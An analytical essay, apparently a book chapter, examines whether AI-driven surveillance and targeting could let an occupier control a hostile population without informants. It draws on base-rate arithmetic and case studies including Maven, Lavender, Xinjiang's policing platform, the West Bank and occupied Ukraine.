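The table shows the probability of control for a mostly silent population and a fairly talkative one, with the effectiveness of force held at 0.9.

| Sensors | Civilians silent (i = 0.1) | Civilians talk (i = 0.6) | Gain from talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 9% | 54% | 45 points |
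| s = 0.5 | 49.5% | 72% | 22.5 points |
| s = 0.9 | 81.9% | 86.4% | 4.5 points |

With sensors at 0.9, the occupier would have control with a probability of 81% even if nobody ever told it anything.

Good sensors would also give the occupier less reason to provide services. The government in Berman and colleagues' model provides them only because they make people more willing to inform. In the earlier example, where the community's dislike of the government is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, one more unit of services raises *i* by 0.1. That adds 9 percentage points to the probability of control without sensors, but only 0.9 points when *s* is 0.9. An occupier that cared only about control would therefore probably build fewer clinics.

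Evidence from Afghanistan fits the idea that aid works by buying information. Chou (2012), in *Violence and development assistance in Afghanistan*, examined three reconstruction programmes and found no statistical reduction in violence from any of them. Only small military-funded projects conditional on people sharing information appeared to help somewhat.

The insurgents would also have less reason to limit their violence. If the occupier already knew most of what informants could say, angering the neighbours would do the insurgents little harm. Civilians could then get fewer services from the occupier and less restraint from the insurgents. A real occupier might still want clinics for other reasons, such as keeping its workers healthy.

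The extended formula rests on some assumptions that favour the sensors. It counts everything they report as true, although a real system would also flag innocent people. It assumes that what the sensors miss is independent of what civilians leave unreported. If the cameras could reveal only things that civilians would have reported anyway, then with *i* at 0.6 and *s* at 0.5, total information would stay at 0.6 instead of rising to 0.8. The formula also assumes that the occupier can buy *s* without any local help, but a system that learns to recognise fighters needs examples of known fighters, and many of those names would come from informants.

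### Why an accurate test can accuse mostly civilians

Because fighters are rare, even small error rates matter. Suppose 20,000 fighters live in a country of 10 million people, and the occupier runs a test on everyone. The test flags 99% of fighters (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of civilians (its specificity). It flags 19,800 fighters, but it also flags 99,800 of the 9,980,000 civilians, so about five out of six people on the list are civilians.

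The share of flagged people who really are fighters is the test's precision. In general,

precision = fighters flagged ÷ (fighters flagged + civilians flagged)

The next table leaves sensitivity at 99% and changes only the specificity.

| Specificity | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19,800 | 99,800 | 17% |
| 99.9% | 19,800 | 9,980 | 66% |
| 99.99% | 19,800 | 998 | 95% |

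The precision an occupier needs depends on what it does with the list. A person picked at random has a 0.2% chance of being a fighter, so a list on which 17% are fighters greatly helps an investigator decide whom to look into next. But if soldiers arrested everyone on it, they would detain almost 100,000 innocent people, many of whose relatives might then take up arms.

The same test is much more precise where fighters are common. In a town of 100,000 with 5,000 fighters, it would flag 4,950 of them and 950 civilians, so 84% of the people flagged would be fighters. An occupier could therefore get good results by searching only places it already knew to be hostile, though it would miss fighters who lived elsewhere.

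The arithmetic also depends on classing everybody as either a fighter or a civilian. In an insurgency, a farmer may carry a message once because he is afraid to refuse, and a teenager may keep watch for a week and then stop. Somebody has to choose a rule for whether these people count as fighters, because greater specificity can't settle it. A wide definition raises the measured precision, because more of the people on the list fit it, but it doesn't help find those who plan and carry out attacks.

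### Combining sources of data

An occupier would use more than one test. Suppose it has two, one using phone records and the other using cameras, each with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and it acts only on people whom both flag. If their errors are independent, both tests will wrongly flag only one civilian in 10,000. The list then contains about 998 civilians and 19,602 fighters, and precision rises from 17% with one test to 95% with two. Requiring both tests to agree also means missing about 200 more fighters.

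The best technical argument for expecting machines to identify fighters among civilians is that each additional independent source of data would reduce the number of false accusations. A modern state can draw on payments, travel, messages, faces and vehicle movements.

In practice the errors would often have a common cause. A man whose brother is a fighter may share a house with him, call him, travel in his car and appear beside him on camera. A doctor who treats the wounded or a shopkeeper who sells them food may also show up in several sources. The sources correctly record that these people are close to fighters, but treating that closeness as a sign of being a fighter produces the same error in each test. If the camera test wrongly flags half of the civilians whom the phone test wrongly flagged, instead of 1%, the combined list holds 49,900 civilians. If it still has the same 19,602 fighters,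 its precision is 28%.

Tests can also share mistakes because their designers trained them on the same examples. If the police had mostly arrested young men from one district, every test trained on those arrests could be too quick to suspect young men from there, whatever kind of data it analyzed.

The number of sensors is a poor guide to how well an occupier could identify fighters. Evidence of what a person did, such as a recording of them planning an attack, may be more useful than ten more records of whom they met.

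### Finding vehicles and places

From 1968 to early 1973, the United States used an automated surveillance system called Igloo White in its war against guerrillas in Vietnam. Aircraft dropped sensors that picked up sound and ground vibrations along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a computer centre in Thailand. Analysts there estimated the position and speed of convoys and directed bombers to them.

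In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards puts the cost at close to $1 billion a year. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks in a single year than were believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. Edwards writes that the other side had learned to fool the sensors with decoys such as recordings of truck noise. Enough supplies got through for North Vietnam to invade the South with tanks and heavy artillery in the spring of 1972.

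Igloo White rarely had to distinguish fighters from civilians, because few civilians drove trucks through that part of Laos at night. But its operators could not reliably tell a truck from a recording, or a destroyed truck from one that had driven on. Sensors were more useful in early 1968 around Khe Sanh, a besieged American base where the Marines used them to aim artillery. Almost everyone moving near the base was a North Vietnamese soldier, so the Marines were usually right to treat a detection as enemy movement.

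A much later American system, Raven Sentry, tried to predict attacks in Afghanistan. Spahr (2024) describes the project in *Raven Sentry* as a participant, having been chief of staff of the coalition's intelligence directorate while it took shape. As American troops went home in 2019 and 2020, the coalition lost many of its informants, aircraft and analysts. Its intelligence officers worked with engineers from Silicon Valley on a model that warned of attacks on district and provincial centres. The model used only unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, press reports and social media posts.

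The team trained the model on three databases of past attacks and then had it monitor 17 commercial sources for unusual activity. It usually issued a warning only when several anomalies coincided. The team aimed for at least 48 hours' notice. In tests covering five violent provinces, the model responded to more than 41 attacks and gave that much notice in most cases. By October 2020, analysts judged it about 70% accurate. Spahr does not define accuracy, which could mean the share of warnings that came true or the share of attacks that the model predicted. The difference matters because the team accepted false alarms to avoid missing attacks. The Taliban's victory in August 2021 ended the experiment.

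Raven Sentry's warnings covered places and periods, never individuals. A false alarm wasted some analysts' time or sent a drone to the wrong town, so 70% accuracy could be good enough for warnings but far too low for a list of people to arrest.

Some of the signs of a coming attack came from civilians, who closed markets early or stayed away from mosques when they expected one. This gave the coalition information without anyone deciding to inform. It supports the idea that *s* can be high when *i* is low, since people who hide fighters still have to keep their children away from attacks. But Afghan partners had helped the team recognise which signs mattered, and Spahr writes that American analysts could not have spotted some of them. The team therefore still had local cooperation when it built the model, even if it needed less afterwards.

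### Maven in Somalia

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and other imagery. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, examines its early use in Somalia, where the United States had been fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab for years. Shabibi cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to date Maven's arrival there to December 2017, and compares alleged American strikes in the two years before with those in the two years after.

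Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from The Intercept's version. The number of strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the 54 additional civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths came from a rise in deaths per strike, from about 0.39 to 0.52. One or two very deadly strikes can change totals this small considerably.

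Maven may have had little to do with either increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". That loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The Intercept acknowledges these other causes and adds that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Palantir, which makes the current Maven system, replied that its technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war.

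The figures count against the idea that Maven made strikes in Somalia much safer, unless the looser rules hid a large improvement. They cannot show that the software caused any deaths. A fall in civilian deaths would not have proved that the United States had got better at finding al-Shabaab's members, since striking less often can also reduce deaths.

During the 2019 American raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi reports that it was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is right, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but the detection did not establish who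 was inside.

### Phones and tips in Iraq

The ordinary mobile phone may have done more than any other technology to expose insurgents in Iraq. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, compared data on Iraq's mobile network from 2004 to 2009 with records of violence and found that wider coverage reduced insurgent attacks, even though phones also help insurgents coordinate. They attribute the fall to phones making it safer for people to inform on insurgents.

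Phones also let governments listen in. Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose* explains that the more insurgents use phones, the more chances there are to intercept their communications. It says intercepts played a key role in leading American forces to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Military reports also credited tips with helping to find him. In the extended formula, tips belong to *i* and intercepts to *s*. Either could have produced the fall in attacks, but only a fall caused by intercepts would support Meserole's forecast.

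Insurgents in different countries reached different conclusions about whether mobile networks helped or hurt them. Those in Afghanistan and India targeted the networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that did too little to keep them running, according to Shapiro and Siegel's *Coordination and security*. The networks' effect on violence also varies. A 2013 study of Africa by Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found more organised violence in places with mobile coverage.

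Declassified American military records provide better evidence on tips. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) compares weekly tips to Coalition and Iraqi forces with civilian casualties in the week before, in 13 Iraqi provinces over 60 weeks from June 2007. Each additional civilian casualty that Coalition forces caused led to about 0.8 fewer tips the following week, and each one that insurgents caused led to about 0.5 more.

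A typical province produced around 20 useful tips a week, so the Coalition could lose a noticeable share of them after one bad incident. A single tip sometimes led to a large store of weapons or a prominent insurgent. The study covers accidental deaths and injuries during fighting, not deliberate killings, and treats their timing as close to random. The stronger reaction to harm from the Coalition may be chance (p = 0.16), but it makes sense, because people angry at the Coalition could simply stay silent, while those angry at the insurgents had to risk calling, and insurgents sometimes checked the call records on people's phones.

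The counts include only tips that operators judged useful. According to the US military, the Iraqi tip lines received more than 5,000 calls a day, three in four of which were harassment or death threats. Insurgents seem to have made some of these calls to block the lines. An automated system could sort such calls much faster than the operators did, but it would still have to work out which plausible accusations were true.

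Machine errors would hurt an occupier that still needed tips. If it has moderate sensors (*s* = 0.5) and raids on the wrong houses reduce cooperation (*i*) from 0.6 to 0.1, its probability of control falls from 72% to 49.5%. With *s* at 0.9, the same loss of cooperation lowers that probability by less than five percentage points. The population could therefore do much less to punish mistakes by an occupier with very good sensors.

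### Naming individuals in Gaza

The most detailed claims about machines that pick out individuals come from Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

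The officers said the army checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90% correct. The army then approved wide use of the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, whose communications resembled those of militants. The officers said the army at times permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each strike on a junior militant.

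The Israeli army has denied this account and said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and army directives. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

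Another system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the army until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army's target-producing machine had generated 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas officers had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. The army has said that the Gospel makes recommendations to human analysts, who decide whether to accept them. The increase in speed is well established, since the army itself publicized it, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct.

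If the officers' figures are right, 10% of 37,000 is 3,700 people wrongly marked, out of some 2.2 million inhabitants. That implies a specificity of about 99.8%, or nearer 99.3% if we count only the roughly 550,000 adult men. These are good figures for a technology that was young at the time, but Gaza was a favourable place for it because fighters made up perhaps 1.5% of the population, more than seven times the share in the example above. In that country of 10 million with 20,000 fighters, a system with the same population-wide rate of false alarms would wrongly mark about 17,000 civilians. Even if it found every fighter, only about 54% of the people it marked would be fighters.

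The 90% figure also measured affiliation with an armed group, which is broader than taking part in attacks. It came from the army's own intelligence, not an independent source. Israel had decades of records on Gaza's people, and a new occupier would start with far fewer.

Two years of bombing and ground fighting killed most of Hamas's senior commanders and tens of thousands of civilians, but Hamas's men were policing parts of Gaza again within days of the October 2025 ceasefire. Israel did not try to govern Gaza for most of that time, so the war is a poor test of whether better identification of fighters makes occupation easier.

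### Hiding from AI

If machines get better at finding people, people might develop better ways to hide. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine the contest between hiding and finding. They expect AI to let armies combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts can. The hiding side could also use AI to run what they call "fog of war machines".

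ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes "fog-of-war machines" that would coordinate decoys and false radio traffic with the movements of real forces, so that the enemy's AI faced too many plausible targets. Armies have long done this by hand, as the Allies did with their phantom armies before D-Day. The machines' name comes from Geist and Blumenthal's *Military Deception* (2019), which pointed out that most of what sensors collect is irrelevant, noisy or deliberately false, while signs of a real target are rare and often ambiguous.

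Heitzenrater and colleagues offer two reasons why more computing power would not be enough for the finder to win. First, no AI, however intelligent, can analyse information it does not have. Second, combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the amount of data grows. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and engineers routinely solve many such problems well enough, for instance when they plan delivery routes. An opponent could try to create the worst cases on purpose, but would need a lot of equipment and good knowledge of the finder's system.

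The analysis concerns wars between the United States and a peer rival with its own factories and advanced AI. A guerrilla organisation would have neither on that scale. An AI-dominant occupier might also run the phone network and the power supply, and could notice unusual equipment appearing in a city it already monitored. Unlike a tank division, insurgents live among millions of people who resemble them and whom the occupier may not want to kill. These people already serve much the same purpose as decoys, but they hide a fighter less well once the occupier can track each person individually, which no army could do when the main theories of guerrilla war took shape.

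Spahr also expects adversaries to learn to trick AI systems and corrupt their data. These methods may stop working as the occupier's software improves, and the people relying on them may not find out until some of them are arrested.

### What current models change

The early accuracy figures are out of date. According to Manson's book, as reported by The Intercept and relayed by Bot Mutiny, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%. Those models dated from about 2017, and vision systems at the end of 2026 are far better. Raven Sentry's 70% figure is also six years old, and it came from a small team that had to enter much of its data into spreadsheets by hand.

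The larger change is in how much human labor analysis requires. If a human analyst needed one working day to investigate each of the 119,600 people the 99% test flagged, the whole list would take 478 analysts a year, at 250 working days each. They would all need to know the language and the local families. Current models can read messages, transcribe speech, review video and compare records, and an occupier can run thousands of copies at once. The occupier could investigate everyone on the list and do so again each week.

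This makes the 17% figure much less of an obstacle than it would have been in 2005. A screening test with many false alarms is tolerable if a careful and cheap investigation follows it. The investigation raises precision only as far as it adds evidence the first test lacked. An AI that reread the same phone records, however intelligently, might clear the shopkeeper because his calls concerned rice and flour. It would be less able to judge someone whose records were ambiguous, or to identify a fighter who had left few records.

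Collecting data is therefore likely to matter more than analysing it from now on. Cities are full of phones and cameras, and a rich occupier could add more. In a mountain district with few phones, it would have to rely on aircraft, sensors it installed itself or people willing to talk. The occupier would also find the first months harder than later ones, because it would know little about who normally lived where. An insurgency that formed before the invasion might use those months to act, but one that tried to organise two years later would have to recruit under observation.

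### What would settle the question

To test a system convincingly, researchers would have to measure its precision and sensitivity in a real population and have investigators check the flagged names against separate data. They would need to publish the results, along with how common fighters were and how much of the evidence came from informants. The test would also have to run long enough for the insurgents to adapt. A government could introduce the system in some districts before others and compare the changes in attacks and wrongful arrests, much as the Iraqi phone study compared places as coverage spread. If attacks fell even in districts where civilians had stopped giving tips, that would be strong evidence that machines could work without civilians' consent.

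Nobody has published a test of whether machines can find fighters among civilians, and the records that might allow a rough one are getting scarcer. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior American official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But when Airwars (2026) investigated his death, a spokesperson told it that the US military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database.

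The US military had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). It stopped publishing its estimates of casualties and civilian harm in 2025, so repeating the Maven comparison with today's much better software would mean relying on outside monitors. Targeting records would also cover only people a government tried to kill. Police files from places under constant surveillance, such as Xinjiang and the West Bank, would be closer to what an occupier needs to know, because most of the people it wanted to find would be living at home and going to work.

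## What surveillance of whole populations has achieved so far

China in its north-western region of Xinjiang, Israel in the West Bank and Russia in occupied Ukraine all expect armed opposition and collect information on much of the population, including people they do not suspect of anything. Attacks in Xinjiang appear to have stopped. In the West Bank, new armed groups formed despite the surveillance, and in occupied Ukraine, sabotage and killings of officials have continued on a small scale. None of these governments is an occupier with dominant AI, and China was policing a region it had ruled since 1949.

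### How the system in Xinjiang works

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. The police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a database that combines records from many sources and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes it in detail. The organisation obtained a copy of the police's phone app and hired a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer it. They could read the app's code and many of its screens but could not log in to the central system, so it is unclear how much of the system's analysis used anything like AI.

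The platform tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and draws on records of electricity use, petrol stations and parcels. Officials add what they learn on home visits, including a person's blood type and the colour of their car. The authorities have also taken DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65.

An investigation runs roughly as follows.

1. The platform registers a departure from what it treats as normal, such as a person using somebody else's phone or more electricity than usual.
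2. It sends a task to an official, with the person's address and identity number.
3. The official questions the person or their relatives, may search the phone for any of 51 internet tools that the app lists as suspicious, and reports whether the police should look further.
4. Officials decide whether to detain the person, restrict their movements or leave them alone.

The restrictions vary in severity. Some people are sent to prison or to a "political education" camp. Others may not leave their home district, enter public places or travel abroad. Checkpoints enforce these limits by scanning ID cards and faces. Human Rights Watch notes that this lets the authorities control movement almost as tightly as under Mao while still letting most workers travel to their jobs. An occupier that wanted labour from a population it distrusted would find this more useful than a curfew.

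Much of the platform appeared to run on simple rules. If the person driving a car was not its registered owner, for example, an official had to investigate. Most of the behaviour on the list had no clear connection to terrorism.

A leaked police bulletin, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, shows how quickly such rules could fill the camps. According to the bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. A year at that rate would put some 815,000 people in camps, which is consistent with outside estimates that the camps held up to a million. The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's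 Muslims* (2020) describes another leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had apparently flagged before officials evaluated them.

This took a great deal of labor. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and watch families. If they had all served at once, there would have been one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region. From late 2016 officials also had to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted roughly 100,000 advertised security jobs in the year to summer 2017. The police opened thousands of small street-corner stations. ASIS International's *UN Investigation Finds Human Rights Violations* describes how ethnic minorities had to stop for checks while other people went through a separate channel.

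The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and one official wrote that colleagues' eyes were red from trying to keep up with the platform's demands. The authorities also detained some officials they considered disloyal. An occupier that relied on local police could use the same kind of software to monitor them.

Much of the platform's data came from officials questioning people at home, with no real option to refuse. This information fits neither source in the previous section's extended model, because nobody chose to give it, as they would a tip, and no sensor could have collected it alone. Meserole called this method "brute force". Current language models could take over much of the reading and cross-checking, but a person or machine would still have to visit people's homes to question them.

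### Why the attacks stopped

Before the crackdown, Xinjiang had deadly but scattered attacks, mostly with knives, vehicles and homemade explosives. A bombing at a market in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed dozens of people in 2014. The Chinese government says there have been no terrorist attacks since early 2017, and no attack since then has been well documented. The state tightly controls information from the region, so small incidents could have gone unreported, but a sustained insurgency would have been hard to hide for so long.

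Beijing credits lawful policing and what it calls de-extremisation. *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang*, its white paper of March 2019, says that separatists, religious extremists and terrorists had long endangered people of all ethnic groups. The government described the camps as vocational training centres and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. According to the white paper, the authorities had broken up 1,588 violent gangs, arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices since 2014 (Hong Kong Free Press, *China claims nearly 13,000 terrorists arrested in Xinjiang*, 2019).

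Even if these figures are right, they average about eight arrests and little more than one explosive device per gang. These groups held no territory and had nothing like the Taliban's bases in Pakistan or the Viet Cong's supply routes. Chinese law also defines terrorism so broadly that some of the people arrested had probably never planned any violence.

Beijing's numbers also count against the idea that the platform identified terrorists precisely. Even if all 12,995 people were terrorists and all of them were among a million detainees, only 1.3% of the detainees would have been terrorists. The government could answer that the camps were for people exposed to extremist ideas, a much wider group. But then the policy worked by confining a large part of the population, and the authorities did not need to know which of them were dangerous.

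Mass detention is therefore the main rival explanation for the end of the attacks. A million detainees is about one in thirteen of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims, and a larger share of the young men who might have fought. The authorities also took away passports, and official figures show that prosecutors charged about 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021. All of this began within about a year, so the dates cannot separate the effect of these measures from that of the cameras and the platform.

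When Associated Press reporters visited in 2021, many of the checkpoints and much of the razor wire had gone, although residents were still afraid. Surveillance may therefore help to keep a population quiet with fewer police once the government has crushed opposition. But imprisonment may also explain the quiet, because many of the people most likely to resist were still in prison and everyone else knew what had happened to them.

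### Cameras and protest in the rest of China

Studies of other parts of China can better separate the effects of surveillance from those of mass detention, though they measure protest and arrests, not insurgency. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether face recognition reduces unrest. Police buy more of the software after unrest, so a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that it causes protests. The study uses the weather to avoid this problem.

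They combined news-based records of protests, demands and threats with records of what local police forces had bought. They then used 18 weather measurements, together with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, to predict when a place was likely to have unrest. Finally, they checked whether weather that favoured unrest produced less of it where the police already had more face recognition. The main result is

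effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

where A is the amount of face recognition the police had bought, measured in standard deviations above the average. (A standard deviation is a common measure of how widely places differ.) In an average prefecture, one standard deviation more of the favourable weather raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more face recognition it raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less.

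The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The estimated reduction was larger where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Beraja and colleagues put it at half in those places, though their published coefficients imply about 60%. Cameras without the software had no effect, and neither did AI bought by other government departments. This makes it less likely that well-run places simply had both more technology and less unrest, but nobody assigned the software at random. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

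Researchers found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying surveillance software, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. In Xinjiang, however, the police added staff and technology at the same time. This may be because software can more easily replace patrol officers who watch for protests than officers who search homes and run camps.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) examined what local governments do with better information. A dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly discontented citizens has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance with public services. A dictator who can identify the opponents can arrest them instead, which is cheaper. Xu therefore predicted that surveillance would increase arrests and reduce spending on services.

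China's police introduced a system of databases, internet monitoring and street cameras in stages, which allowed Xu to compare counties that had it with counties that did not. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates

effect = (change in counties with the system) − (change in counties without it)

Like the comparison of Iraqi districts, this one removes lasting differences between the two groups but assumes that they would otherwise have changed in the same way. Xu found that security spending and arrests in the two groups had moved in parallel beforehand.

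| Outcome | Estimated effect of surveillance |
|---|---|
| Spending on public security | 4–12% higher |
| Political prisoners per county and year | 0.1 more, against an average of 0.13 |
| Hospital beds | 2.4% fewer |
| Grain production | 4.7% lower |

Xu describes the second result as nearly a doubling. But 0.1 more prisoners in each of the 660 pilot counties comes to only about 63 a year, and the data exclude cases that outsiders never learned of. The last two rows mean that services and farming grew more slowly than elsewhere, not necessarily that they shrank. Both fit what the extended model implied about an occupier with good sensors.

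By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. These explanations have opposite implications for an occupier, and the data are not enough to decide between them. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday matters, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched.

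Xu restricts the theory to stable dictatorships. In most of China, the police can send two officers to arrest a dissident at home without facing armed attack on the way.

### Face recognition in the West Bank

About three million Palestinians live in the West Bank, which Israel captured in 1967. Most governments and the International Court of Justice consider it occupied, while Israel calls its status disputed. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Israeli soldiers were photographing Palestinians with a phone app called Blue Wolf. The app matched faces to a database and showed a colour indicating whether the soldier should detain the person or let them go. Former soldiers said units competed to take the most pictures.

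In 2023 Amnesty International described a related system, Red Wolf, at checkpoints in Hebron. It could add people's faces to the database without their consent and helped soldiers decide whom to let through. The Israeli army has said that its security operations are necessary and that it tries to limit the harm to Palestinians' daily lives, but would not discuss its capabilities.

In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence branch, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft reviewed the claims, found evidence for parts of them and cut off some of the unit's services the following month.

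The sensors have not replaced informants. In 2014, 43 veterans of Unit 8200 wrote that the unit gathered private details, such as illnesses or sexual orientation, that Israel could use to pressure people into informing. The army said it had no record of the specific abuses they described. If the veterans were right, interception helps recruit informants as well as reducing the need for them, and an occupier with better sensors would find it easier to coerce people into informing.

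Armed groups formed despite the surveillance. From 2021, young men in the Jenin refugee camp organised what they called the Jenin Battalion, and another group, the Lions' Den, appeared in Nablus in 2022. Some of them posted their names and faces online, so Israel hardly needed face recognition to identify them. To arrest or kill them, it sent soldiers into crowded neighbourhoods where the fighters were armed and expecting an attack. One raid on Jenin in July 2023 involved about 1,000 soldiers.

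In early 2025 the Israeli army moved into the camps at Jenin, Tulkarm and Nur Shams. About 40,000 people left their homes, and Defence Minister Israel Katz said they would not be allowed to return for the time being. The army said it was dismantling militant networks and had allowed residents to leave but had not ordered them to. Israel's intelligence services had watched these places for decades, but the army still relied on troops and bulldozers there.

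The groups grew mainly in cities where the Palestinian Authority is responsible for policing and had lost much of its control. No comparable group formed in Hebron's old centre, where Israeli soldiers and face-recognition cameras are present every day. This is consistent with surveillance working best where the occupier already has people on the ground. But the soldiers might have prevented such a group without the cameras, and better sensors in Jenin would not have restored the Palestinian Authority's standing there.

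### The fence around Gaza

Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005 and afterwards watched the territory mostly from outside. In December 2021 it completed a barrier about 65 kilometres long that cost around $1.1 billion. The barrier had cameras, radar, underground sensors and remotely operated guns, and was supposed to let a small force guard the border.

On 7 October 2023, in the attack that began the Gaza war, Hamas and its allies broke through Israel's barrier around Gaza in dozens of places and took 251 hostages. The Israeli army's inquiry, published in February 2025, put the number of attackers at more than 5,000 over the day and found that fewer than 800 soldiers had been defending the border. The attackers disabled many of the cameras and remote guns early on, and the division responsible for the border could not function as a fighting force for several hours.

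Israel had collected much relevant information beforehand. The New York Times reported that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack, a document of about 40 pages, more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a more senior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Commanders believed that Hamas wanted calm and could not carry out an operation on that scale. The inquiry criticised this belief and the army's reliance on the barrier.

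More capable AI might have connected the plan with the exercises sooner, but a human analyst had already done so. The AI's warning would have helped only if commanders had trusted it more than the analyst's and had enough soldiers nearby to act on it. The attack is therefore weaker evidence about how well sensors can find individuals than about what happens when a government removes people because it expects machines to be enough. An occupier that automated its garrison would run a similar risk unless its machines could fight without the network connecting them.

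Gaza also shows how far an armed organisation can develop when the state watching it does not control the ground. Hamas, which had governed the territory since 2007, trained thousands of men and dug hundreds of kilometres of tunnels despite some of the heaviest aerial surveillance in the world. In Xinjiang, where the state does control the ground, officials would have visited within days if a group had tried to rent a training site.

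### Filtration and passports in occupied Ukraine

Russia's occupation comes closest to that of a newly arrived conqueror. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian forces began putting civilians through what they called filtration. Researchers at Yale University identified at least 21 filtration sites in and around the Donetsk region. Officials there photographed and fingerprinted people, questioned them about their politics and searched their phones, often copying the contacts. They let most people go, held some for weeks and sent others to prison.

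The US State Department estimated in July 2022 that Russia had interrogated, detained and deported between 900,000 and 1.6 million Ukrainians. The Russian embassy in Washington had described the sites where people were questioned as checkpoints for civilians leaving the combat zone, and said the checks were meant to prevent sabotage. Moscow says the people it moved to Russia were evacuees. Ukraine's human rights ombudsman has estimated that about 16,000 civilians are in Russian detention.

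Russia then compiled the records that a domestic government would already have had. Residents began to need a Russian passport for pensions, medical care and secure ownership of their homes. In March 2025 Russia's interior minister said that 3.5 million people in the four regions Russia annexed in 2022 had received one. A decree that month required Ukrainians without Russian papers to regularise their status or leave by 10 September 2025. Russian officials present the passport programme as a simplified route to citizenship.

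Each application gives the state a photograph, an address and a list of relatives. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems, including the Xinjiang platform and Russia's Sfera, and found that using centralised administrative records for policing and political punishment was one of the features that enabled repression. Walter had argued that a foreign invader lacks a domestic government's networks and databases. Russia needed about three years and the threat of expulsion to acquire much of these.

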